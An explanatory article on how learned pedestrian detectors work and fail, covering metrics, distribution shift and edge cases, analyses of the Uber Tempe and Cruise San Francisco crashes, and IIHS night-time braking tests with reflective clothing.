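# Testing pedestrian and object detection on rare and dangerous cases

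## How a learned detector finds people and why unusual inputs defeat it

Pedestrian detection means finding people in a vehicle's sensor data early enough for the vehicle to brake or steer around them. Most current systems use a detector, a trained model that marks objects in the data and gives each one a class, such as person or car. Developers train the detector on labelled examples instead of writing rules for what a person looks like. Workers draw boxes around the people and vehicles in a large set of images, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its boxes agree with theirs. These detectors are used in robotaxis, delivery robots and automatic emergency braking (AEB), a driver-assistance function that brakes when it predicts a collision.

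A detector usually does well on scenes that resemble its training images. Unusual clothes, an unusual location or poor light may cause it to miss a person it would otherwise find. Such cases are rare, so they have little effect on an average score, but a single miss can kill someone. Engineers and regulators therefore test these cases separately.

### From a camera frame to the brakes

Vehicles find people mainly with cameras, radar and lidar. Many combine these sensors, and some rely on cameras alone. A camera records the brightness and colour of light from each direction, which is good for telling a person from a post but gives no direct measure of distance. Radar measures distance by timing radio echoes and speed of approach from the change in their frequency, but its picture is too coarse to show much shape. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud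 of points. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) found that lidar detectors locate objects precisely but misidentify small ones such as strollers, which return few points. Camera detectors recognised objects well but estimated their distance poorly.

The detector shrinks each camera frame to a fixed size, often 640 by 640 pixels, and passes it through the layers of a neural network. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later layers respond to larger patterns such as a head and shoulders. In YOLOv8, a widely used family of detectors, the network produces three grids of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells, for small, medium and large objects. Each of the 8,400 cells outputs a candidate box and a score between 0 and 1 for every class the model can detect. The highest class score is the box's confidence score.

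Nearly all the candidate boxes are useless, and many of the good ones are duplicates, because neighbouring cells produce almost the same box around the same person. The software first discards every box whose confidence score falls below a set value, the detection threshold. A step called non-maximum suppression then keeps the highest-scoring box in each group of heavily overlapping boxes and deletes the rest. In a crowd, this step sometimes deletes the correct box of a person standing behind another. The remaining boxes are the detector's output for the frame.

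A single frame doesn't show where a person is going, so the system tracks each object by linking detections over time to estimate its speed and path. Planning software projects that path forward and commands braking if it would meet the car's own. Tracking can fill in a frame or two in which the detector misses someone, but it can't recover a person the detector misses in every frame. It can also fail when the system keeps changing an object's class, as happened before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

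All of this has to happen at a useful distance. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, estimate that distance with a simple formula:

distance = v² / (2μg) + v·t + 6 metres

Here v is the car's speed, μ the friction between tyre and road, g the acceleration of gravity and t the processing time. The 6 metres cover a safety margin and the length of car ahead of the rear axle. At 30 km/h, with 0.4 seconds of processing and a slippery road (μ = 0.3), the formula gives about 22 metres. At that distance, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is about 190 pixels tall in the street photographs that Feifel and colleagues used. At 60 km/h the formula gives roughly 60 metres, where the same person would be only about 70 pixels tall.

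### Counting misses and false alarms

To score a detector, testers compare its boxes with boxes that people drew by hand. The two never agree to the pixel, so testers need a rule for when they agree well enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), also called box overlap:

IoU(A, B) = area of (A ∩ B) / area of (A ∪ B)

The IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. Suppose the hand-drawn box is 50 pixels wide and 150 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels to the right. The overlap is 40 × 150 = 6,000 pixels and the combined area is 9,000, so the IoU is 0.67. A 20-pixel shift lowers the IoU to 0.43. Most tests require more than 0.5, so they would count the first box as a correct detection but not the second.

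A real person with no matching box is a miss, or false negative. A box that matches no real object is a false alarm, or false positive. The badly placed box in the example therefore counts twice, once as each. From these counts come the two standard measures:

recall = people found / (people found + misses)

precision = people found / (people found + false alarms)

Both depend on the detection threshold. Suppose a frame contains four people and the detector proposes five boxes: one person at 0.92, a second at 0.71, a litter bin at 0.48, a third person at 0.33 and a shadow at 0.12. It proposes nothing for the fourth person, who is standing half behind a van.

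| Detection threshold | People found | Misses | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 75% | 60% |

Lowering the threshold eliminates some misses but adds false alarms. No threshold recovers the fourth person, because the detector produced no box for that person.

False alarms matter because a car that brakes hard for shadows annoys its driver and risks being hit from behind. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) weighs them against misses. Let λ be the number of false alarms that a user would accept to avoid one miss, and let p be the probability that a given box holds a real object. On average, keeping the box produces 1 − p false alarms, and dropping it does as much harm as λp false alarms. Keeping it is therefore better when p ≥ 1/(1 + λ). The cut-off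 is 0.1 if a miss is as bad as 9 false alarms, and 0.01 if it is as bad as 99.

The number of false alarms that come with a given miss rate also depends on the weather and the time of day. Taylor and colleagues ran a large YOLOv8 model on dashcam frames, counting vehicles, two-wheelers and people together. They set the confidence threshold on clear days so that the model would miss no more than 20% of objects on average. At night, the same threshold missed 28 to 36%. Lowering it enough to bring misses back to 20% produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for any braking system to act on. Even at a threshold of 0.001, 11 to 18% of objects had no matching box.

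A false alarm leaves a detection to inspect, but when a detector misses a person, the planning software gets no sign that anyone is there. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) reports that, at a threshold of 0.5, a YOLOv8 model found 64.3% of the people in COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. COCO includes crowds and tiny background figures, so that percentage does not carry over to a car's camera, but a detector in a car also gives no warning when it misses someone. To provide a warning, Zimmermann and colleagues trained a second model that compares the detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose image model and rejects images on which the two disagree. In the accepted images, the detector found 84.5% of the people. The gain comes from setting hard images aside, so a moving car still needs a safe way to respond to the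 frames that the second model rejects.

### What an average hides

If a detector finds 950 of the 1,000 people in a test set, its recall is 95%. But if 40 of the 1,000 appear in photos taken in rain at night, and the detector finds 24 of them, its recall on that test slice (a part of the test set that testers score separately) is only 60%.

The overall figure barely registers the problem. If the detector had missed all 40, overall recall would still be 92.6%, and if it had found all 40, 96.6%. The slice holds 4% of the people and 16 of the 50 misses, which is 32%. The overall figure also depends on a mix of conditions that somebody chose when assembling the test set. On a route where 30% of pedestrians appear in rain at night, the same detector would find about 86% of them, with no change to the model at all. (Forty people is also a small sample, so the 60% is itself uncertain.)

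Published benchmarks show similar gaps. Research on pedestrian detection often reports results on the "reasonable" subset of the CityPersons street-scene dataset, which leaves out people who are less than 65% visible or under 50 pixels tall. Feifel and colleagues list a 2022 detector, F2DNet, with an average miss rate of 8.7% on that subset and 32.6% on people who are mostly hidden. They also point out that the filter sometimes excludes people it is important to detect, such as a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car in one of their example images. Their alternative sorts people by how near they are and by what is hiding them, so that missing someone at braking distance no longer counts the same as missing someone in a distant crowd.

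### Why training leaves gaps

The general term for this problem is distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. The safety engineer Phil Koopman explains it with road surfaces in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. In his example, the training data form two clusters, one from dry days and one from wet days. A road still damp after rain lies between the clusters, and the model may treat it arbitrarily as either. A frozen road lies far from both, so the model has no basis for any response. Smaller shifts can also matter. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) reports from earlier research that pedestrian detectors can lose accuracy when the city, camera viewpoint or crowd density changes.

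Detectors fail on unusual objects partly because their training data contains few examples of them. In nuScenes, a public dataset of driving scenes, the most common class has 1,670 times as many labelled examples as the rarest. Ma and colleagues, in a 2026 revision of their study, retrained existing detectors on all 18 nuScenes classes and scored them by average precision, which combines precision and recall across all thresholds on a scale from 0 to 100. One 2026 detector that uses both camera and lidar scored 79.8 on classes with more than 50,000 examples and 9.2 on classes with fewer than 5,000. An older lidar detector scored 0.1 on children. The usual nuScenes scoring hides this because it merges children, police officers and construction workers with adults into a single pedestrian class made up mostly of adults.

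However, these scores count a child labeled as an adult as an error, although a car would presumably brake for either. Much of the shortfall does seem to come from wrong labels. Ma and colleagues' best combination of a lidar and a camera detector scored 29.2 on the rare classes, and 73.6 when they replaced the camera detector's boxes with hand-drawn ones, so the lidar had evidently located many of the rare objects already. For a braking system, a wrong label matters most when it changes the predicted movement, as when a child is labeled as a traffic cone.

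Training reinforces any feature that helps to predict the label, whether or not the feature belongs to the object, and more data does not cure this. Pedestrians in training images mostly stand on pavements and crossings, so the detector learns to treat these places as evidence of pedestrians. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) isolated this effect by leaving an object untouched and replacing everything around it. Across five detectors of different designs, misses rose by 90 to 227%, while false alarms fell. The objects were things such as vehicles, animals and furniture, so the study did not test pedestrian detection specifically.

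Because pasted images can look fake and detectors may react to the pasting, Zlotnikov and colleagues also tested unaltered photographs, ranking the objects by how often each kind appears in that kind of scene. In the fifth of cases with the least usual surroundings, detectors missed 29 to 66% more objects than in the middle fifth. The effect therefore appears in real photographs too, though it is smaller than in the pasted images. For pasted objects in the least usual surroundings, the share with any well-placed candidate box fell by 22.5%, while the scores of the remaining candidates fell by only about 3%. Most of the loss therefore happens before the detector applies its score threshold, and lowering the threshold recovered only part of the lost recall. Adding about 11,000 altered images to one detector's training set helped more, cutting misses on ordinary photographs by 9 to 21%.

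A detector also has a fixed list of classes. Training treats anything without a label as background, which teaches the model to ignore objects that are not on the list. In use, the detector either assigns an unlisted object to a listed class or misses it. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each happens, using photographs from which every listed class had been removed by hand. The detectors missed most unlisted objects. Even with add-on methods for flagging unknown objects, they found only about 14% of those resembling a listed class, as a zebra resembles a horse. For models trained on driving scenes and shown objects far outside them, the figure was between 3 and 9%. Every driving system's list includes "person", but the outline of someone carrying a mattress may not fit any listed class well.

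A detector's confidence score often doesn't drop when the input is unusual. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) describes a detector without a giraffe class that labelled a giraffe as a horse with a confidence score of 0.96. The model had been trained to separate horses from the other listed classes and from background, so an animal that looked more like a horse than any of those could score highly. The information needed to tell the two animals apart was still present earlier in the network. Lee and colleagues compared the features inside the box with those of known objects in boxes of similar size. On a scale from 0 to 1, the giraffe's fit was 0.002, against 0.92 for a real horse. Because the method needs a box to work on, it can't find objects that the detector missed.

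A detector is calibrated when its scores match its actual success rate, so that boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. Calibration often breaks under distribution shift, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), and the detector can become either overconfident or underconfident. The giraffe is a case of overconfidence. Taylor and colleagues found underconfidence in fog, where boxes to which their method gave about a 9% chance of being real were real 17% of the time. Poor calibration undermines the cut-off rule described above, because a cut-off at 1/(1 + λ) depends on accurate probabilities.

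### Edge cases, corner cases and the operational design domain

Engineers use several terms inconsistently for situations that defeat a detector. *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) reports that many authors treat "edge case" and "corner case" as synonyms. The distinction is still worth keeping because the two need different tests.

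An edge case is a rare situation that the designers did not provide for and that needs specific attention. In an example from his own team's work, Koopman describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones, where people commonly wear such clothes. Once engineers know about this gap, they can collect images of yellow raincoats and test for them, and the situation is then, strictly speaking, no longer an edge case.

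A corner case is a rare combination of conditions that are each expected on their own. An example is a pedestrian in dark clothes stepping out from behind a parked van, on a wet road, into the glare of oncoming headlights. The designers will have thought of each of these four conditions, but they may have no images of all four together, and good results on each one separately do not guarantee a good result on the combination. The number of combinations doubles with each condition that can be present or absent, so ten such conditions give 1,024 combinations.

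The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and light in which a system is designed to work. If a shuttle's domain is dry campus roads in daylight, a pedestrian in a night-time snowstorm lies outside it, and the maker has not promised that the detector will find that person. The maker must still provide a way to keep the shuttle from driving in those conditions, and should test whether the shuttle detects the snow and stops. Edge and corner cases can both arise well inside the domain, where the system is expected to handle them.

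Koopman now prefers a broader definition, under which an edge case is anything the training data under-represent, even if it is common in the world. He argues that any mistake by an automated vehicle, apart from equipment faults, is then an edge case by definition. This usefully stops companies from dismissing a failure as a freak event. It is less helpful for planning a test, because testers have to decide what to try before anything has gone wrong.

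On either definition, collecting more data runs into the same difficulty. Koopman compares it to learning about a lottery by buying a million tickets, which will probably not include the grand prize, the reason people play. Severe crashes are similarly rare per mile. There are also so many kinds of rare event that the chance of meeting one of them is not small, even if each is very unlikely. Koopman doubts that developers will ever gather enough examples to cover them all, and he notes that retraining on a known problem does not always fix it.

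## Two self-driving car crashes in which a person was sensed but not recognised

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, which left ample time to stop. Five years later, in San Francisco, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then drove off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Its software had tracked her for more than half a minute before the impact.

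Both crashes have unusually detailed public records. The log of the Tempe crash appears in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. A technical annex, the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, describes the software in more detail.

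### How the Tempe car kept losing her path

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with a lidar, eight radars and a ring of cameras. It was driving itself north at about 44 mph (71 km/h) in the right-hand lane of a dry, lit street, with one employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The woman was crossing from the central median, on the car's left, at a place without a crosswalk. She wore a dark coat, and her bicycle had no reflectors facing the car. She becomes visible in the car's forward video only about two seconds before impact. The radar and lidar, which supply their own illumination, sensed her much sooner.

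Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a goal typical of that class and from the object's tracking history, meaning the places where the software had already located it. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally be expected to continue along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the tracking history. That left it with only one position, which is not enough to calculate a speed.

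The log shows what this did to the woman's predicted path:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
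| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 4.2 seconds, the label changed from "other" to "vehicle". This erased the history, so the software predicted that she would stay where she was. At 3.9 seconds, the label was still "vehicle" and a short history had built up, but the software now predicted that she would travel alongside the car, because vehicles usually follow their lane. Then the label changed again and the process restarted, and none of these predictions put her in the car's path.

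Her actual path was simple and can be roughly reconstructed from the lane widths in the report. She was about 3 metres from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before impact and about 6 metres from it 3.9 seconds before impact, so she was moving at about 1.8 metres per second. At that pace, she would be about 13 metres from the kerb after another 3.9 seconds, inside the car's lane, which ran from roughly 10 to 14 metres. These positions are approximate, but they suggest that the system could have predicted the collision almost four seconds ahead by extending her path in a straight line, without classifying her.

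At 1.5 seconds she was partly in the car's lane, and the label was "other" again. The software treated her as stationary and planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. At 1.2 seconds the label changed back to "bicycle" and the software predicted a collision, but it was too late to steer around her.

### What the report says about people away from crosswalks

According to the NTSB, pedestrians not near a crosswalk "are also not assigned an explicit goal", so the software did not start by assuming that they might be crossing. It could still predict a crossing from a person's measured speed, as long as it kept detecting them as a pedestrian. News coverage often reduced this to a claim that the car could not recognise jaywalkers.

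In Tempe, the software never labelled the woman a pedestrian, so this fallback was never available. For the same reason, giving pedestrians a crossing goal would not have helped her without other changes, because the goal depended on a label that she never received. (One sentence in both NTSB documents blames the lack of a crosswalk for the failure to classify her at all. That fits poorly with the rest of the account, where location affects the goal and not the label, and it may just be loose wording.)

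Uber knew that people might cross mid-block. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber also used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers.

### One second without braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking force faster than a set limit. In an emergency, it held back braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the car did not signal that the second had begun. Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms, which could make an unfinished system brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily.

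If the danger remained after one second, the car braked if braking within the limits could still prevent the collision. If it could not, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

The car was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.2 metres per second, when the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It was already slowing slightly for a planned turn, so it covered roughly 22 metres in the time that remained. The distance needed to stop at the permitted rate was:

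v² / 2a = 19.2² / (2 × 7) ≈ 26 metres

The car therefore could not stop within its limits, and the software did not apply emergency braking. The brakes could slow the car faster than those limits allowed. Police tests found that it could slow at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it in about 20 metres if full braking had begun instantly.

The second limit was on jerk, the rate at which braking could build up. Uber had set it at 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to 7 m/s². By a rough calculation, if the car had braked immediately but within both limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed falls to about 23 mph. Removing only the one-second delay, the best-known part of the design, would have achieved fairly little because the software predicted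 the collision too late.

Even so, braking too weak to stop the car might have saved her by giving her time to walk clear. The damage was slightly towards the passenger side, the side she was walking towards, so she was probably past the middle of the car's front. The NTSB describes a simulation in which Volvo tested its own AEB system on 20 versions of the crash, varying her walking speed and angle. In 17, the AEB slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three the impact speed was below 10 mph. The AEB would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency.

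Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so it tested the braking but not the detector. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, supplied some of the missing evidence by driving a standard XC90 at the crash speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. But Volvo's system was off in Tempe because Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own software was driving. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

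### The official cause

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road and the system, rather than the software, as the probable cause. It found that she had been distracted throughout the trip by her phone, which records showed was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds. Investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond.

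The NTSB listed three failures by Uber as contributing factors. The company assessed risk poorly, oversaw its operators ineffectively, and lacked adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. The NTSB attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash. It had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the footage. The NTSB also listed as contributing factors weak oversight by Arizona's transport department and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

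This ordering reflects the investigators' view of a system under development. They expected its detector to make mistakes and asked what else would protect people when it did. Uber had switched off Volvo's AEB, restricted its own emergency braking and removed the second crew member, which left one person as the main safeguard.

### Replaying the crash on later software

Uber changed all the design choices described above. Its software now kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross mid-block. Uber also removed action suppression and let the car brake hard even when braking could only reduce the severity of a crash. It then ran the sensor data from Tempe through a September 2018 version of the software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the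 original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact and prevented the crash.

That is worth knowing, since a company that failed this test should not return to the road. But the developers already knew the right answer and had changed the software in response to this crash, so a pass gives little evidence of how the software would handle a different person on a different street.

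The replay is also weak evidence about the individual repairs. The new software recognised the woman early, so the replay would hardly have tested whether it could follow someone whose label kept changing. To test that repair, engineers would have to force the label to change during the replay and check that the software kept its predicted path. The September version also included changes that were not made in response to the crash, and the NTSB does not report any attempt to separate their effects.

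Replaying a real emergency also cannot show how often the car would brake unnecessarily, which was why Uber had suppressed braking. Uber's only evidence on this came from road driving. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then its cars were limited to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At 44 mph a car must react to objects much farther away, where they are harder to identify. A better test would have combined many variations of the crash, as in Volvo's simulation, with a large number of ordinary drives in which the car should not brake hard.

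### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to investigate its crash, and filed their reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The reports are not fully independent. Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out, and Exponent relied on data from Cruise. Parts of Exponent's report are also blacked out. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reassembled the timeline from the two reports and advises readers to assume that the reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

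The empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. Both cars set off when the light turned green. A woman then began to cross on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The Cruise software had been tracking her as a pedestrian for about 30 seconds and correctly predicted that she would leave the car's lane before it reached her. The car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in that lane. Koopman argues that this conflicts with California's rule that drivers must slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

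She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, and the Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. Exponent found that, up to this point, the Cruise car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both her and the Nissan. Their predicted paths pointed to a collision. But the planning software checked only whether either of them would enter the Cruise car's path, and did not consider what would happen if they hit each other.

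The woman was carried onto the Nissan's bonnet and roof, and within a second the Cruise software was tracking her only intermittently. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The software last classified her correctly about 0.3 seconds before impact. The car began to brake 0.25 seconds before impact, for an obstruction in the road that it had not identified, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

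Cruise said publicly that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent concluded more cautiously that the collision "may not have been avoidable", and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it either. Koopman objects that, by Exponent's own calculation, braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact. However, she landed in the lane at that instant, so the car would have had no time to detect her. Koopman has a stronger argument that the car should have slowed down in response to a crash in the next lane. It had 2.9 seconds after the Nissan hit her, and braking even slightly earlier could have made the impact less severe.

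### Why the car moved again

After a collision, the software used the last tracked positions of nearby objects to work out which part of the car had been hit. The woman was so close to the front of the car that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

Because of that error, the car tried to pull over to the outermost lane, which was its programmed response to a side impact. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but a mistake in its map kept the software from recognising this. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, it set off again, reaching 7.7 mph with the woman underneath.

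Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left wide-angle camera the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The car finally stopped because the software treated a difference in wheel speeds as an equipment fault. According to Luu's notes on the law firm's report, the pullover could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

Exponent found that the missing "pedestrian" label did not contribute to the pullover. After a collision, the software treated anything that was not a vehicle or other large object as though it were a person. However, it lacked an accurate position for the person. In Tempe, the unstable label contributed to the crash because Uber's software erased the tracking history each time the label changed.

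Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and updated the collision-detection software. It stated in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) that an updated car would have remained stationary on 2 October. Like Uber's replay, this is a developer's statement about one known crash. Cruise also spent about three weeks searching its past driving data and simulating comparable situations, but the recall report gives no results from those simulations. Cruise did not report that the updated car could recognise a person's legs beside its wheels.

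Koopman suggests that after a collision the car should wait for remote staff before moving, a precaution that would not depend on recognising the person. Staff connected to the Cruise car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over.

### Testing a detector and testing a vehicle

Testers can cheaply score a detector on thousands of recorded scenes. A vehicle test puts the complete car on a track, usually with a pedestrian dummy, and measures whether the car stops and, if it doesn't, how fast it is going at impact. Engineers can also run intermediate tests that simulate parts of the system, for example by sending made-up detections to the tracking and planning software.

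These tests would have exposed different faults in the two crashes:

| Fault | Test of the detector alone | Test of the vehicle or its other software |
|---|---|---|
| Uber: changing labels | Night-time sequences of people pushing bicycles, scored for changes of label | Track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle |
| Uber: lost tracking history | None | Simulation of a person walking steadily while the label changes |
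| Uber: suppressed braking | None | Track test with a dummy that appears late, recording impact speed |
| Cruise: no anticipation of a nearby crash | None | Simulation of a collision in the next lane |
| Cruise: person lost after the first impact | Sequences of dummies falling or lying close to the bumper | Track test with a soft dummy on the ground |
| Cruise: frontal impact recorded as a side impact | Position errors at very short range | The same track test, continued after contact |
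| Cruise: unrecognised legs | Side-camera images of legs near the wheels | The same track test, with the dummy partly under the car |
| Cruise: map error | None | Simulation with deliberately mislabelled lane edges |

How testers score the detector also matters. Uber's system would have done well from 5.6 seconds before impact if they had counted only whether it registered an object where the woman was, but it would have failed every time if they had also required the correct class. Neither score would have shown that her predicted path kept disappearing. A detector that processes ten frames per second and mislabels every tenth frame is right 90% of the time, but software like Uber's would never build up even one second of tracking history from its output.

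Vehicle tests can miss faults too. A walking dummy without a bicycle might not have exposed Uber's problem, because the software could have labelled it a pedestrian throughout and predicted its path from its speed. A car can also pass a test despite a weakness in its detector. The Cruise car braked for an obstruction it could not identify, so a test that recorded only whether it braked would not have revealed that the software had lost track of a person.

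A test for Uber's suppressed braking would need harmless situations as well as dangerous ones, as in the false-activation tests of the US braking rule. Otherwise, a car could pass by braking hard for everything. A test based on the Cruise crash would have to continue after contact. If testers stopped recording when the car first came to rest, they would miss the pullover.

Someone still has to think of these tests, and the reaction of Cruise's staff shows why that is difficult. Koopman reports that they used terms such as "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether the car could have kept tracking the woman after the Nissan hit her. He advises developers not to let their own sense of what is reasonable override a methodical search for hazards. For a car that drives in city traffic, such a search could start by asking, for each person nearby, what the car should do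 if another vehicle hits them.

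## Braking tests with pedestrians in reflective clothing

Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, so at night a driver can see a person wearing it in the headlights from much farther away than a person in dark clothes. Road workers, police officers and schoolchildren wear it for that reason. In track tests in the United States and Germany, the AEB in some cars responded late or not at all to a pedestrian dummy in retroreflective clothing.

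The tests used ordinary production cars. They recorded whether the car braked but not its detector's output, so the cause of the failures is still disputed.

### Three cars and four outfits

Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three small SUVs for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. The cars were 2023 models of the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. Each car's braking system used at least one forward-facing camera, and two also used radar. The cars approached a crosswalk in the dark at 40 km/h while an adult-sized dummy crossed from the near or far side.

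The dummy wore one of four outfits:

- black clothes
- black clothes with a highly retroreflective running jacket
- black clothes with retroreflective strips, 3 cm wide, on the limbs and major joints
- white clothes

The layout of the strips comes from research on human vision. People readily recognise a walking figure from the movement of its joints alone, so strips on joints such as the wrists and ankles help a driver recognise the bright shapes as a person.

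The crosswalk was either unlit (0 lux) or lit by light towers to an average of 10 or 20 lux. The US Federal Highway Administration recommends 20 lux for crosswalks. The cars used their low beams with every combination of outfit and lighting. They were also tested with high beams, but only for the dummy in black on the unlit road.

Kidd and Spivey measured how much of its speed each car lost before it reached the dummy. A reduction of 100% means that the car stopped in time, and anything less means a collision. The averages for the Honda and the Mazda on low beams were:

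| Car and road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed in any run with the reflective strips. The comparison is clearest for the Mazda, which at 20 lux lost 84% of its speed for the dummy in black, slowing from 40 km/h to an average of about 6 km/h by the time it reached the dummy. When a few narrow strips were added to the same black clothes, it hit the dummy at the full 40 km/h.

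The Honda's column of zeros is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the zeros come from the unlit road, where, with its low beams on, the car didn't slow for any outfit. Those runs can't show an effect of clothing. The effect appears only under the street lighting, where the Honda slowed for black and white clothes but never for the jacket or the strips.

Making the dummy easier for a person to see did not reliably improve the cars' braking. The jacket helped the Mazda brake on the unlit road but worsened its braking at 20 lux. White clothes produced the Honda's best results, but the Mazda slowed by only about a third when the dummy wore them, regardless of the crosswalk's lighting. High beams helped both cars, raising the Honda's speed reduction from 0 to 40% and the Mazda's from 30 to 68% on the unlit road with the dummy in black.

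The Subaru, which had the best of the three systems, stopped in every run but one, with the reflective strips at 10 lux. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that it still slowed by more than 80% in that run. This seems to be a mistake, because the 82% in the results is the average for all the runs in that condition, most of which were complete stops. Kidd and Spivey give the Subaru's average over all 53 runs as 98%. With 52 complete stops, that is only possible if the car lost no more than about 20% of its speed in the remaining run, so it probably hit the dummy at more than 30 km/h.

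### How much the IIHS numbers support

Overall, the Honda hit the dummy in 84% of 55 runs, the Mazda in 88% of 59 and the Subaru in 2% of 53. These percentages depend on the mix of conditions, and half of the low-beam conditions involved reflective clothing. They also don't measure severity. The Mazda hit the dummy slightly more often than the Honda but slowed more on average, by 41% compared with 22%, and impact speed strongly affects whether a pedestrian survives.

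The testers made at most three runs for each combination of outfit, lighting and crossing direction. They stopped after two if the car had nearly or fully stopped both times, or had barely slowed both times. They averaged slightly more than two runs per combination, so each percentage in the table rests on four or five runs. That is enough to support the result for the reflective strips, because about a dozen runs per car all came out the same way. Four or five runs are too few to explain why the Honda did better with white clothes at 10 lux than at 20. Kidd and Spivey did no significance tests, citing the small number of cars and the differences between them.

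The CR-V had earlier earned "advanced", the second-highest grade, in IIHS's night-time rating test, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. The Forester had earned the top grade, "superior", and IIHS had not rated the CX-5 at night. The grades ranked the Forester and the CR-V in the right order, but they did not indicate that the CR-V would fail to brake for a dummy in a reflective jacket.

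Mazda responded that its engineers were already using the results, with special attention to pedestrians at night, according to CarSifu's *Car safety tech has ‘blind spot’ for high-vis jackets, study suggests*.

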